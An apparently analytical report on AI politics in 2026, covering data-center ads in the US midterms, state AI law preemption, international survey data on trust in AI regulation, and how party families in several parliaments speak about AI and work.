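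*Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reported that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in battleground areas, based on a Hart Research poll for the advocacy group Climate Power. But voters preferred Democrats on every issue in the NBC exit polls except immigration, according to *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026). The advantage on data centers would stand out only if it were larger than the party's advantage on the economy, voters' main concern.

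### Did the ads work?

Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on ads about data centers (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026, *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war*), more than twice what the AI super PACs spent. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats and their allies ran ads about holding technology companies accountable, compared with two such ads from 2020 to 2024. The group argues that campaigns test messages before paying to air them, so this many would not have chosen one that failed.

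But shortly before the election, operatives from both parties told the New York Post that attacks on data centers were doing badly with voters. Reason cites an analysis of advertising data that found Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't.

That finding doesn't show that the ads backfired. Campaigns advertise most where they expect a close race, so a Democrat in a safe seat could win easily without buying any ads about data centers. Reason offers another explanation, that Republicans had also turned against data centers, which left Democrats with little to attack.

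Comparing similar places would be more informative. Ohio is well suited to this because Sherrod Brown lost a Senate race there in 2024 and won one in 2026, when he called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Researchers could test whether towns near a planned data center moved further toward Brown between the two races than other towns with similar voting histories. They would have to account for developers often building in fast-growing suburbs, where politics may be changing for other reasons. So far journalists have mostly offered single cases. For example, Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, points to data centers to help explain a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd District.

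### What the election changes in law

President Trump had tried to stop state AI laws before the campaign began. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal bill that would preempt state AI laws.

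The order told them to leave some state laws alone, including those on child safety and most of those on data center infrastructure, so the bans voters approved in November are largely outside the administration's plan. Laws like New York's RAISE Act, which makes large AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, are more likely targets.

Preemption was also a main goal of Leading the Future's donors. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, wrote in July that the super PACs were trying to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promoted them. The election has made preemption harder. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against a ban on state AI laws, and from January Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote. They can easily stop a bill that only overrides state laws. Some of them might accept preemption in exchange for strict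 federal rules, roughly the trade Anthropic's leaked draft proposed.

Passing strict rules of their own will be much more difficult. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of both chambers. The 47 or more supporters of a federal moratorium far outnumber the ten House Democrats who had sponsored one in June, but they make up less than a tenth of Congress.

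A narrower law on electricity bills has a better chance of passing. Before the election, Husted sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, which aimed to keep households and small businesses from paying for grid upgrades that data centers need. The bill failed, but Democrats campaigned on the same issue.

States can act sooner. Slade and colleagues count six winning candidates for governor who support a moratorium, four of whom will replace Republicans. Like the new members of Congress, they take office in January 2027, so they have only made promises so far. Hinojosa may be able to keep part of her promise without the legislature, since Abbott paused new grid connections on his own authority. A lasting ban on construction would probably need a new state law.

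## How do attitudes to AI companies and regulation differ between countries?

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34% across the 25 countries and 16% in South Korea (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*).

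Optimism about AI, trust in AI companies and trust in one's own government to regulate them don't always go together. Germans worry much less about AI than Americans do and are far more confident that their country can regulate it, yet they have an even stronger preference for rules that put safety first.

### Who is optimistic about AI?

The broadest collection of figures is *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index report. Much of its data comes from an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. On average, 59% agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said such products made them nervous, so at least one person in ten said both. North Americans and Europeans were mostly less excited and more nervous than others. Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half of people were nervous.

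Southeast Asia looks less enthusiastic in Pew's survey than in Ipsos's. Only 14% of Indonesians were more excited than concerned, a slightly smaller share than in Germany, and 32% were more concerned than excited. Part of the difference comes from the questions, because Ipsos asked about excitement and nervousness separately, while Pew asked people to weigh excitement against concern, and 49% of Indonesians said they felt both equally. Pew also interviewed Indonesians face to face, whereas Ipsos's respondents were probably more urban and better educated than the country as a whole.

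The table combines figures from Poushter and colleagues with Ipsos's results on trust in government, as Stanford HAI reports them.

| Country | More concerned than excited (Pew) | More excited than concerned (Pew) | Trust own country to regulate AI (Pew) | Trust own government to regulate AI (Ipsos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 50% | 10% | 44% | 31% |
| Brazil | 48% | 10% | 36% | 48% |
| UK | 39% | 13% | 57% | 39% |
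| Indonesia | 32% | 14% | 74% | 76% |
| South Africa | 30% | 18% | 64% | 55% |
| Germany | 29% | 17% | 70% | 49% |
| Japan | 28% | 16% | 41% | 32% |
| India | 19% | 16% | 89% | 65% |

In every country Pew surveyed, only a minority of people were mainly excited about AI. The highest share was 29%, in Israel. Relatively few people in Germany and Japan were mainly concerned, because more than half felt equally concerned and excited. The share who were mainly concerned was also low in India, partly because about a quarter of Indians gave none of these three answers.

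Opinion is also moving in different directions. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose by 12 points in Germany and 5 in Britain. In India, nervousness about AI rose by 14 points in one year, more than in any other country Ipsos surveyed.

### Trust in AI companies and in governments

Trust in AI companies is the hardest of the three attitudes to compare, because international surveys seldom cover the companies that train AI models. Ipsos asked about companies that use AI, which include banks and supermarkets, and found that an average of 48% of people across 30 countries trusted them to protect their personal data. The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries and found that 53% of employees trusted AI at work, though employees can trust a chatbot to summarize a report without trusting the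 company that developed it. The share who trusted AI at work was between 40% and 48% in most North American and European countries and much higher in India, China and Nigeria.

Lundgren and Tallberg asked people in seven countries about their confidence in technology companies in general. In most of the countries, people had more confidence in the companies than in their government, especially in India and South Africa. Morning Consult asks a better question for measuring attitudes to AI companies. In more than 40 countries, it asks whether people trust a particular AI brand "to do the right thing" and lets them say that they don't know. But a well-known brand such as Google could still score well in one country because of its search engine or phones.

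The US ranks differently across surveys of trust in government to regulate AI. In Ipsos's survey, Americans had the least trust in their government to regulate AI responsibly, at 31%, and Singaporeans had the most, at 81%. In Pew's survey, the US was below the middle but above Greece (22%), Argentina (33%), Brazil (36%), Italy (37%) and Japan (41%).

Across the 21 countries in both the Ipsos and Pew surveys, the correlation between the two sets of results is only about 0.3, and it is zero without India and Indonesia. In Ipsos's survey, 61% of Argentines and 40% of Canadians trusted their government, while in Pew's, 33% of Argentines and 64% of Canadians trusted their country to regulate AI.

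The wording may explain some of the difference between the surveys. Ipsos asked about the government acting "responsibly", while Pew asked about the country regulating "effectively", which could bring to mind courts and civil servants as well as the current leaders. But that should have moved most countries in the same direction, and Pew's figures were higher in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK but lower in Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Italy. The samples probably differed as well, particularly in Latin America, where Pew interviewed people in person. It is therefore fairly safe to say that people in one country trust their government more on AI than people in another only if both surveys agree, as they do in finding Indonesians more trusting than Americans.

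Countries with similar levels of trust can also have different levels of distrust. In Pew's survey, 47% of Americans distrusted their country to regulate AI and 9% weren't sure. In Japan, 39% distrusted their country to do so and 21% weren't sure.

American regulation also matters to people outside the US, because most of the best-known AI developers are American. Across the countries Pew surveyed, a median of 37% of people trusted the US to regulate AI effectively. The share was 37% in the UK and 33% in Germany. A median of 53% trusted the European Union to do so, and 27% trusted China. Among Americans, 43% trusted the EU, about the same share as trusted the US.

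### What people in seven countries chose

Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment avoids some of these problems because people chose between proposals instead of rating their trust. The table shows how many percentage points more often people in each country chose proposals with one feature than with its opposite. A negative number means they preferred the opposite. The last column gives their average agreement that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7.

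| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national rules | AI requires regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 22 | 5 | 3 | 5.54 |
| Germany | 21 | 6 | 4 | 5.30 |
| US | 17 | 3 | 0 (not significant) | 5.40 |
| South Africa | 14 | −3 (not significant) | 7 | 5.07 |
| Brazil | 9 | −3 | 5 | 5.28 |
| India | 3 (not significant) | 2 (not significant) | 5 | 4.77 |
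| China | 1 (not significant) | 10 | −4 | 5.59 |

The preference for safety ranges from 22 points in the UK to almost nothing in China. In their main text, Lundgren and Tallberg describe India's preference as modest and only China's as not statistically significant, but in their supplement they report that both fall just short of significance. India's margin of error runs from about −0.2 to 6.2 points. Both preferences are significant when the researchers don't weight the answers, so people in the two countries probably have a slight preference for safety.

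Brazilians were the only public with a clear, though small, preference for rules written by technology firms. That preference came from proposals about the workplace, and Brazilians did not prefer the firms when the proposals concerned policing or warfare. South Africans followed the same pattern, which makes sense if people think employers know their own workplaces best but don't want a company to decide how the police or the army may use AI.

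People in China strongly preferred government rules and were the only ones to prefer national rules to international ones. Americans had no preference between the two. People in the other five countries preferred international rules, by 7 points at most.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which favors innovation, self-regulation and national rules, is out of step with American opinion. By a rough calculation from their estimates, Americans would choose a proposal with those three features about 40% of the time against an average alternative, and one with the opposite features about 60% of the time. So American policy resembles the less popular option, but a fair number of Americans would still accept it.

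Support for safety depends on what people have to give up for it. In January 2026 Ipsos (2026) published a 21-country survey for Google, which asked whether it was more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI or to protect industries through regulation. Germans chose advances by 63% to 37%, while India was one of the few countries where more people chose protection, by 54% to 46%. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Germans favored safety much more than Indians did. Both results can be right, because Germans may want to protect people from AI but see no reason to protect companies from competition. Google also benefits when people prefer advances, and few respondents would want to oppose advances in medicine.

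### Does confidence in government explain the differences?

Across Pew's 25 countries, the share of people who were mainly concerned about AI tended to be lower where more people trusted their country to regulate it, with a correlation of about −0.5. Australia is a clear exception, where 65% trusted their country and 49% were mainly concerned. Trust in regulation may reduce worry, but the cause could also run the other way. In 19 of the countries, people who were excited about AI had more trust in their country to regulate it, possibly because people who see little danger in AI don't think it needs a very good regulator.

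Confidence in government doesn't explain where people want regulation. Indians trusted their country the most in Pew's survey, but in Lundgren and Tallberg's they agreed the least that AI requires regulation. Americans and Britons trusted their countries much less and agreed more. Differences in age, education, income, views of AI and other characteristics account for only about a quarter of the gap in agreement between India and the UK.

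Trust in government explains somewhat better whom people want to write the rules, as long as it is compared with trust in companies. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in Brazil and South Africa are more open to self-regulation because their governments are less able to control complex technology. That fits Brazil, where only 36% trusted their country to regulate AI, better than South Africa, where 64% did. But Indians and South Africans have especially high confidence in technology companies compared with their governments, which could explain why neither public clearly preferred the government.

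### Growth, jobs and experience with AI

People who expect AI to make their country richer may be more willing to accept its risks. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports that excitement about AI seems tied to people's economic outlook. Lundgren and Tallberg offer a similar explanation for the weak preference for safety in China and India.

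A country's wealth alone can't explain these differences. China, Brazil and South Africa are all upper-middle-income countries, but the preference for safety was 1 point in China, 9 in Brazil and 14 in South Africa. Growth fits better, because the Chinese and Indian economies have grown much faster than those of Brazil and South Africa for decades. Still, with only seven countries, almost anything that China and India share would fit equally well, including size and continent. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how satisfied they were with their country's economy, so their data could show whether satisfied people care less about safety than others in the same country.

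Differences between countries in worry about AI match differences in fear for jobs fairly closely. Stanford HAI reports that 67% of Americans and 68% of Canadians expected AI to eliminate jobs rather than create them, while more than 60% of people in Nigeria, Japan, Mexico, South Korea and India expected the opposite. In Pew's survey, 50% of Americans and 45% of Canadians were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 16% to 35% of people in those five countries. However, people with a good opinion of AI may expect it to be good for jobs without having thought much about jobs.

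Countries that worry more about AI also don't always prefer safety more strongly. In Brazil, 48% of people were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 29% in Germany, but in the experiment Germans' preference for safety was more than twice as strong. Within countries, people who saw AI as a risk did prefer safety more strongly. Something other than worry must therefore explain the difference between Brazil and Germany, perhaps how much each public expects from safety rules.

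In many of the countries in Pew's survey, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of people who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. But across countries, concern tended to be slightly higher where more people had heard a lot about AI, though the correlation of about 0.36 is weak enough to be chance.

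Familiarity with AI does not seem to make people optimistic about it. The US is not one of the most optimistic countries, though 47% of Americans had heard a lot about AI, against 14% of Indians. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026 and 40% thought AI would harm society. Within countries, the link between familiarity and optimism may simply mean that people who like AI read about it and use it more.

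### Do countries that build AI want different rules?

The publics of the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, were the only ones that didn't favor international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental politics, where people's preferences often follow their country's competitive position, since a leading country has more to lose from shared rules.

The explanation fits only those two countries. The ranking of AI strength that Lundgren and Tallberg use also puts the UK, Germany and India in the top ten, and all three publics favored international rules. Perhaps only people in the leading countries see a reason to do without international rules, but they would have to know that their country leads. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found in June 2026 that only 12% of Americans thought the US was ahead of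 China in developing AI, while 36% thought China was ahead and 33% weren't sure.

Americans could also oppose shared rules because they want to catch up. In the same survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in AI, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. The American result may also come from a partisan split like the one in the Fox News poll, if Democrats who want to coordinate with other countries are offset by Republicans who don't.

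The preference for safety has no obvious connection with living in a country that builds AI. It was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US and weakest in India and China, though all five are among the top ten AI-building countries.

### Who answers surveys in poorer countries?

Online surveys in poorer countries mostly reach educated people in cities. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, more than 80% of employees in India said they regularly used AI at work. Yet when Pew interviewed Indians face to face, only 46% had heard even a little about AI. Stanford HAI notes that the Melbourne survey's Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated, and that other data show AI use rising with a country's income. The Melbourne researchers found that differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education, but those controls can't correct for leaving out people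 who never go online.

Lundgren and Tallberg weighted their answers to make up for missing groups, at a high price. Only 5% of their Indian respondents had little education, so some of them count 17 times as much as the average respondent. The standard deviation of the Indian weights is 2.39, and the design effect is roughly one plus the square of that number. The 2,060 Indians in the sample are therefore worth about as much as a simple random sample of

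2,060 / (1 + 2.39²) ≈ 307 people

The same calculation gives about 1,900 for China and 440 for the UK. That is why a 3-point preference for safety in India is hard to distinguish from zero.

Inattentive respondents are a smaller problem. More than half of Indian respondents failed the attention check, the highest share of any country, but the results barely changed when the researchers excluded everyone who failed it.

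Uneven samples may also have affected a finding about elites. People with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety about 8 points less strongly than others did, and government rules about 9 points more strongly. China differed from the other countries in much the same way. Well-educated people with high incomes were much more common in the Chinese and Indian samples than in the American or British ones, so the elite pattern may partly reflect the views of Chinese respondents.

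Interviewing people in person reaches more of the population but doesn't guarantee considered opinions. In Pew's survey, 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI, including 71% who had a lot of trust. Since only 46% had heard anything about AI, at least 43% trusted their country to regulate something they didn't report having heard of. Their answers probably reflect general confidence in India's government, or politeness toward the interviewer.

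### Translation, habits of answering and authoritarian rule

People in some countries agree with survey statements more readily than people in others. Stanford HAI notes that in Ipsos's survey, agreement was very high in Indonesia and China and among the lowest in Japan across many statements. Japan's low trust in its government may therefore partly reflect a reluctance to agree with survey statements. A tendency to agree can't explain all of the optimism in China and Indonesia, though, because people who agree with everything would also have said that AI made them nervous, and fewer than half of respondents in those countries did.

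Similarly, when Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to rate the proposals, Chinese respondents rated all of them higher than people elsewhere did. The choices people made between pairs of proposals don't have this problem.

The effect of translation is harder to check. Lundgren and Tallberg wrote their questionnaire in English and had professionals translate it, but some words have no exact match. The usual German word for safety, *Sicherheit*, also means security, as does the Chinese *anquan*, so some people may have been thinking of crime or foreign enemies when they chose "safety". This probably didn't decide the main result. Despite this shared ambiguity, Germans had one of the strongest preferences for safety and the Chinese had the weakest, and Britons, who read the question in English, answered much like Germans.

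In China, people may also worry about who will see their answers. Their choices matched official policy closely, with a strong preference for government authority and national rules and hardly any for safety over innovation. They may sincerely agree with the policy, have heard little criticism of it, or think it unwise to say that companies should write the rules instead of the state. The experiment partly hid people's views, because each proposal had three features and nobody could tell which one decided a person's choice. But a cautious person could still pick the government's proposal every time. Neither Pew's survey nor Ipsos's published figures on trust in government include China, so there is no comparable figure for how many Chinese people say they trust their government to regulate AI.

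Researchers could get more honest answers with a list experiment. They would show one random group four harmless statements and ask only *how many* each person agrees with. A second random group would see the same four plus "I trust the government to regulate AI". If the first group agreed with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60% of people would trust the government to regulate AI, and no individual would have revealed an opinion. Comparing that figure with answers to a direct question would show how much caution inflates reported trust.

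## Why do populist parties treat AI differently from country to country?

In the US, some of the best-known critics of AI companies are right-wing populists. In most other democracies the radical right promotes AI, and the criticism comes from the radical left and, on data centers, from Green parties. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analyzed 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026 and found that the radical right talks about AI and work much as mainstream conservatives do.

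The results describe populists only roughly because parties were sorted by ideology, not by whether they were populist. Many radical-right parties fit Mudde's definition of populism, but some radical-left parties don't, and some mainstream politicians do.

### How Chueri and Törnberg found speeches about AI and work

Few speeches concern AI and work, so the researchers first searched for words related to AI and automation in many languages. This gave them 19,411 speeches, many of them irrelevant. They kept the search broad because they could discard irrelevant speeches later but could not recover any that the search missed.

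Google's Gemini model then read these speeches in the original language and kept the 5,317 that connected AI with work. In 3,076 of them the connection was direct, such as a claim about wages or layoffs. Gemini also recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity for work, and which of four responses the speaker proposed:

- adoption and investment, such as subsidies for companies that use AI
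- regulation or restriction, such as limits on monitoring workers, moratoriums and robot taxes
- training for workers, students or researchers
- compensation, such as unemployment insurance, shorter working hours or a basic income

A speech could receive up to two labels of each type. Gemini wasn't told the speaker's party, though politicians often give it away.

A human coder checked 538 speeches and agreed with Gemini 97.8% of the time about whether a speech concerned AI and work. A second coder, given 190 deliberately difficult cases, agreed 85.8% of the time. Gemini made more mistakes labeling threats and responses, but far too few to make a party family that mostly criticized AI appear to mostly praise it.

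The subject is still a small part of parliamentary debate. In 2023, 1.06% of speeches came up in the search for AI, and 18.0% of those concerned work:

1.06% × 18.0% ≈ 0.19%

By the first four months of 2026, the share had tripled to 0.57% of speeches, or about one in 175. Most of the growth came from politicians connecting AI with work more often, and the rest came from them talking about AI more.

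### What each party family proposes

Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2% were adoption and investment, 21.8% regulation or restriction, 20.6% training and 2.3% compensation. The table shows how the party families differed. Its percentages cover speeches that clearly described AI as a threat, an opportunity or both, so they can add up to more than 100%.

| Party family | AI as a threat to work | AI as an opportunity | Most common response |
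|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | about 90% | under a third | Regulation or restriction |
| Greens | more often than as an opportunity | less often than as a threat | Even split between regulation and adoption |
| Social democrats | about as often as an opportunity | about as often as a threat | Adoption and investment |
| Liberals, Christian democrats and conservatives | about a third | 80% to 86% | Adoption and investment |
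| Radical right | about a third | 80% to 86% | Adoption and investment |

The radical right mentioned threats slightly more often than mainstream conservatives did, but its rate was much closer to theirs than to the radical left's. Training was about equally popular in every party family, probably because it suits both parties that want more AI and parties that want to protect workers from it.

The 21.8% figure for regulation overstates how many speakers wanted to protect jobs. Chueri and Törnberg grouped the regulation proposals by topic and found that only 27.2% of them, or about 6% of all responses in the study, were safeguards against job losses. Another 36.1% concerned copyright, creative work and the media, and 23.7% concerned rules meant to be compatible with innovation. The grouping was exploratory, so these figures are approximate.

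Opposition parties were somewhat more likely than governing parties to describe AI as a threat and to favor regulation, even among parties of the same family in the same country and year. A party in government has to show economic growth and often buys AI for public services, which may be why it sounds more positive about AI. But the study didn't follow individual parties into office, and the difference between left and right was larger than the difference between opposition and government.

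### Is the US Congress in the data?

The data cover the House of Representatives but not the Senate, because Chueri and Törnberg included only lower houses and single-chamber parliaments. Their paper opens with Bernie Sanders's report on AI and jobs, but the results exclude his Senate speeches, along with those of Josh Hawley and Elizabeth Warren. The data could include speeches by Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who sits in the House.

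The data leave out Steve Bannon and Ron DeSantis, who aren't in Congress. They also leave out town meetings and local campaigns, where much of the American fight over data centers has taken place, and they end before the 2026 election campaign reached its peak.

American speeches, like those in Canada, Taiwan and Germany, leaned strongly toward presenting AI as an opportunity. The study omits most of the prominent American populists, so this result doesn't show that they are quiet about AI. It also assigns each party to a single party family, so speeches by a House Republican who wants to restrict AI are averaged with those of colleagues who don't.

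The study counts a speech about AI only if it also mentions jobs, skills or a similar work-related topic. It would leave out a speech that discussed only chatbots and children, a data center's water use or an AI system that escapes human control. Hawley's campaign to protect children from chatbots would therefore be largely missing even if he were in the House.

Part of the American right fits the international pattern. President Trump dismissed warnings that AI could threaten humanity as a hoax, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Dismisses AI Doomsday Warnings as a Hoax* (2026). The US differs in that well-known politicians and broadcasters on the right openly disagree with him.

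### Why would workers who lose out to machines vote for parties that like AI?

Workers whose jobs are vulnerable to robots have been more likely to vote for the radical right, so one might expect those parties to campaign against AI. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, combined three things to measure each person's vulnerability:

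1. the jobs that a person with the same characteristics would probably have held before automation
2. how easily machines could do those jobs
3. how quickly the person's country was adopting robots

The first step matters because a man who would once have worked in a car factory may now drive a taxi, so his current job would not show how robots have affected his life.

The data covered 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, according to PsyPost. More vulnerable people were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers accounted for nativism, fear of losing status, traditional values and globalization. PRI (2022) reported that they were also more likely to support the radical left, but that effect was about a third as strong.

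Countries that adopt robots quickly may differ in other ways that affect voting. To address this, *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), an earlier version of the research, predicted each country's adoption from the pace in other countries. That pace should reflect better and cheaper robots more than the country's own politics. Adoption predicted this way was still linked to nationalist and radical-right voting.

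The same paper's findings may help explain why the parties don't need to mention robots. More vulnerable people had a gloomier view of the economy and their own well-being, were less satisfied with government and democracy, and felt less able to influence politics. People can feel all this without blaming machines. The researchers calculated vulnerability themselves, and many of these voters may never have thought of robots as their problem. A party can win them over by attacking the government or immigration, whatever its view of technology.

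Another explanation is that the radical right wins these voters with nostalgia. The Institute for the Future of Work describes an earlier study in which people at greater risk from automation moved to the radical right, mostly from mainstream right-wing parties. These people were not already poor but feared losing their social and economic position. The institute argues that the parties offer a return to a mythical past without the new technology. This argument doesn't fit what radical-right politicians have said about AI in parliament since 2023, though a party can be nostalgic about families and factories and still want its country to lead in AI.

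AI may not have the same political effect as robots. *How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?* found that, across 26 European countries, people in occupations more exposed to AI were more likely to support the radical right. But the interviews took place before ChatGPT's release, so few of those people could have been reacting to AI itself. Something else about their occupations may explain the link. In Jacobs's 2026 survey, workers who expected AI to replace them were no more likely than others to favor right-wing or populist parties. If that holds, the radical right has less to gain from opposing AI than the research on robots suggests. AI also threatens the jobs of office workers, who have more education than factory workers and have been less inclined to vote for the radical right.

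### Britain: Greens against data centers, a government that wants both growth and control

In August 2026 Zack Polanski, who leads the Green Party of England and Wales, called for a freeze on approving new data centers in England. He wanted stricter environmental rules and more say for local people, according to the BBC report *Greens call for temporary ban on new data centres* (Eardley and Belli, 2026). Much of the country was in drought at the time. Novara Media's *Zack Polanski Calls for Temporary Ban on 'Energy Guzzling' Data Centres* (2026) quotes him as saying that critical infrastructure means water, electricity and hospitals and "isn't AI for tech billionaires".

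The Green Party's charge in October that the Labour government had been "charmed by corporate lobbyists" also sounds populist. It accompanied a finding that 84% of ministers' meetings about data centers were with businesses or trade associations (Barber (2026), in *Green Party accuses Labour of being ‘charmed by corporate lobbyists’*). That figure is less damning than it seems, because the companies that want to build something usually have the most reason to meet ministers. A comparison with meetings about housing or wind farms would show whether the share is unusually high.

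Prime Minister Andy Burnham refused to pause construction of data centres. The think tank Verdant expected them to create only a quarter of the jobs that the industry group techUK had projected (Stan (2026), in *Burnham won’t pause UK data centres as jobs claims disputed*). In November the chancellor, John Healey, said Britain had to build more data centres but warned against a "free-for-all", and offered support to projects that benefit their communities (Jarvis (2026), in *John Healey says "we have to develop more data centres"*). Labour's position, accepting the technology and managing its effects, is typical of social democratic parties in Chueri and Törnberg's data.

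On November 30 Burnham asked for much stronger control over advanced AI. In Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and said that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham wants other countries to agree on four principles when Britain leads the G20 in 2027:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in
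- developers tell governments and the public about risks and quickly report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham's appeal relied on experts and on talks with AI leaders, so it wasn't populist. He had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis before making it, and he quoted a letter from the government's AI Security Institute to members of Parliament. The letter called it "highly uncertain" how far AI could go in building better AI, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). A governing party can evidently promote data centers and still want to restrain the companies that use them.

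Britain's right-wing parties have been less critical. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, warned that AI companies "won't come here" if Britain regulates too much (Koopman (2026), in *Kemi Badenoch*). Reform UK, the main radical-right party, didn't explicitly mention AI in its 2024 manifesto, according to Civil Service College's *Special Election Webinar*. The website description attached to Reform UK's *Only Reform will keep criminals behind bars* (2026) summarizes the party's program as "common sense policies on immigration, the economy, the NHS and more". Slogans leave out most policies, so the omission of AI shows only that it wasn't one of the party's main selling points. Parliamentary speeches can't provide much more evidence, because Reform won just five seats in 2024.

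Reform may not need to mention AI to attract people who fear it. *UK Compass*, a report on British voters, finds that people leaving Labour are especially worried about AI. Those who still trust the state to act tend to move to the Greens, and the rest tend to move to Reform. A promise to regulate AI would probably appeal more to those moving to the Greens, because people who doubt that the state can do anything useful have little reason to believe it could control OpenAI.

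A right-wing party could still campaign against new data centers. Cheryl Cottle-Hunkin's petition, *Introduce urgent moratorium on AI Data Centres and BESS*, had gathered 32,762 signatures by late 2026. She wants to halt new data centers and large battery sites outside the zones the government has set aside for AI. Her reasons include the loss of farmland, harm to landscapes and heritage, and the need to investigate foreign financing. A nationalist party could easily adopt all of these. The government rejected the petition in September.

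### Germany: Die Linke speaks for restriction

Die Linke, the main radical-left party in the Bundestag, fits the general pattern. Chueri and Törnberg cite a 2025 speech in which a party member presented AI as a risk to workers and argued for public limits on its use. Green and left members have also sought rights for workers when software makes decisions about them, including rights to an explanation and to human oversight.

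These demands mostly concern employers. A company could meet them all while using the most powerful AI available, so they would do little to slow AI developers. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, by contrast, want to stop data centers from being built.

The position of the radical-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) is harder to establish because Chueri and Törnberg report an average for the whole radical right, which may not describe the AfD. But German speeches strongly emphasized AI's opportunities, and the AfD has been the largest opposition party since early 2025. If it had made AI's threat to workers a major theme, the speeches would probably have expressed more worry. This is weak evidence, since the AfD had far fewer seats in the first two years of the study.

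### Australia: a national campaign against data centers

On December 5, 2026, campaigners from across New South Wales rallied in Sydney for a national pause on approving data centers, according to The Queenslander's *Community demands moratorium on data centre approvals* (2026). The Australian Greens had already called for an immediate moratorium in *Moratorium on AI Data Centres Now*. New Zealand's Greens want a one-year pause (The Daily Blog, *Call For One-year Pause On Consenting New AI Data Centres*).

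The climate group 350 Australia uses populist language in its petition, *Demand a National Moratorium on Data Centres*, promising to protect communities from "big tech billionaires and their greed". It wants construction to stop until the law protects local people, the energy supply and the environment. The group also says that by 2036 data centers could use as much power as all the homes in New South Wales and Victoria do now, though similar forecasts in the US have proved unreliable.

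The Business Council of Australia replied that developers already consult communities effectively, according to The Queenslander's *Don't scare off data centre investment* (2026). Not everyone in Australia's governing Labor Party is enthusiastic about AI either. Chueri and Törnberg's examples include a 2026 speech in which a Labor speaker linked AI to risks to jobs or creative work and called for tighter limits.

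Green parties look more hostile to AI in fights over data centers than in debates about work, where they split evenly between regulation and adoption. Water, energy and local consent were Green issues long before ChatGPT, so these parties can oppose AI by opposing data centers without changing what they stand for.

### Which explanations have researchers tested?

Chueri and Törnberg compared party families with each other and governing parties with the opposition. They didn't set out to explain why parties in the same family might differ, and most of the popular explanations remain untested.

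| Possible reason | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| A party's ideology | Family differences in speeches on AI and work, as a correlation |
| Being in government or opposition | Differences in the same speeches, as a correlation |
| Competing issues such as immigration | Only how much each family talks about AI and work |
| Foreign ownership of AI companies | Nothing directly |
| Party systems | Nothing directly |
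| Welfare states | Nothing directly |
| Where data centers are built | Nothing directly |

The statistical model shows why so much remains open. In simplified form, it predicts how likely a speech is to describe AI as a threat like this:

log-odds of a threat = baseline + year + party family + country + individual party

Log-odds express a probability in a form that lets effects be added together. The country term allows a whole parliament to be more worried than others, as Spain's and Italy's are. The last term allows a party to differ from its party family. If Reform UK and the AfD had very different views of AI, the difference would appear in these two terms, not in the published average for the radical right.

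**Ideology** probably explains the most. Chueri and Törnberg argue that parties describe a new technology in the terms they already use. The radical right talks about national strength and the danger of falling behind, both of which are reasons to want more AI. It has less experience of campaigning for workplace rules. Voters may think similarly, since research cited by NatCen suggests that ideology affects support for AI regulation more than self-interest does. But the American right also talks about national strength, and some of its members still want to restrain AI companies. Hawley's religious objections to transhumanism may explain this, because they give conservatives a reason to oppose AI that is unrelated to workplace rules.

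**Immigration** seems a weak explanation. If focusing on it led the radical right to neglect AI, those parties would talk about AI and work less than others do. But party families differed little in how much attention they gave the topic, and the radical left and the Greens seemed to discuss it least. Competing issues could explain why a party's slogans leave out AI, but not why the party praises AI when the subject comes up.

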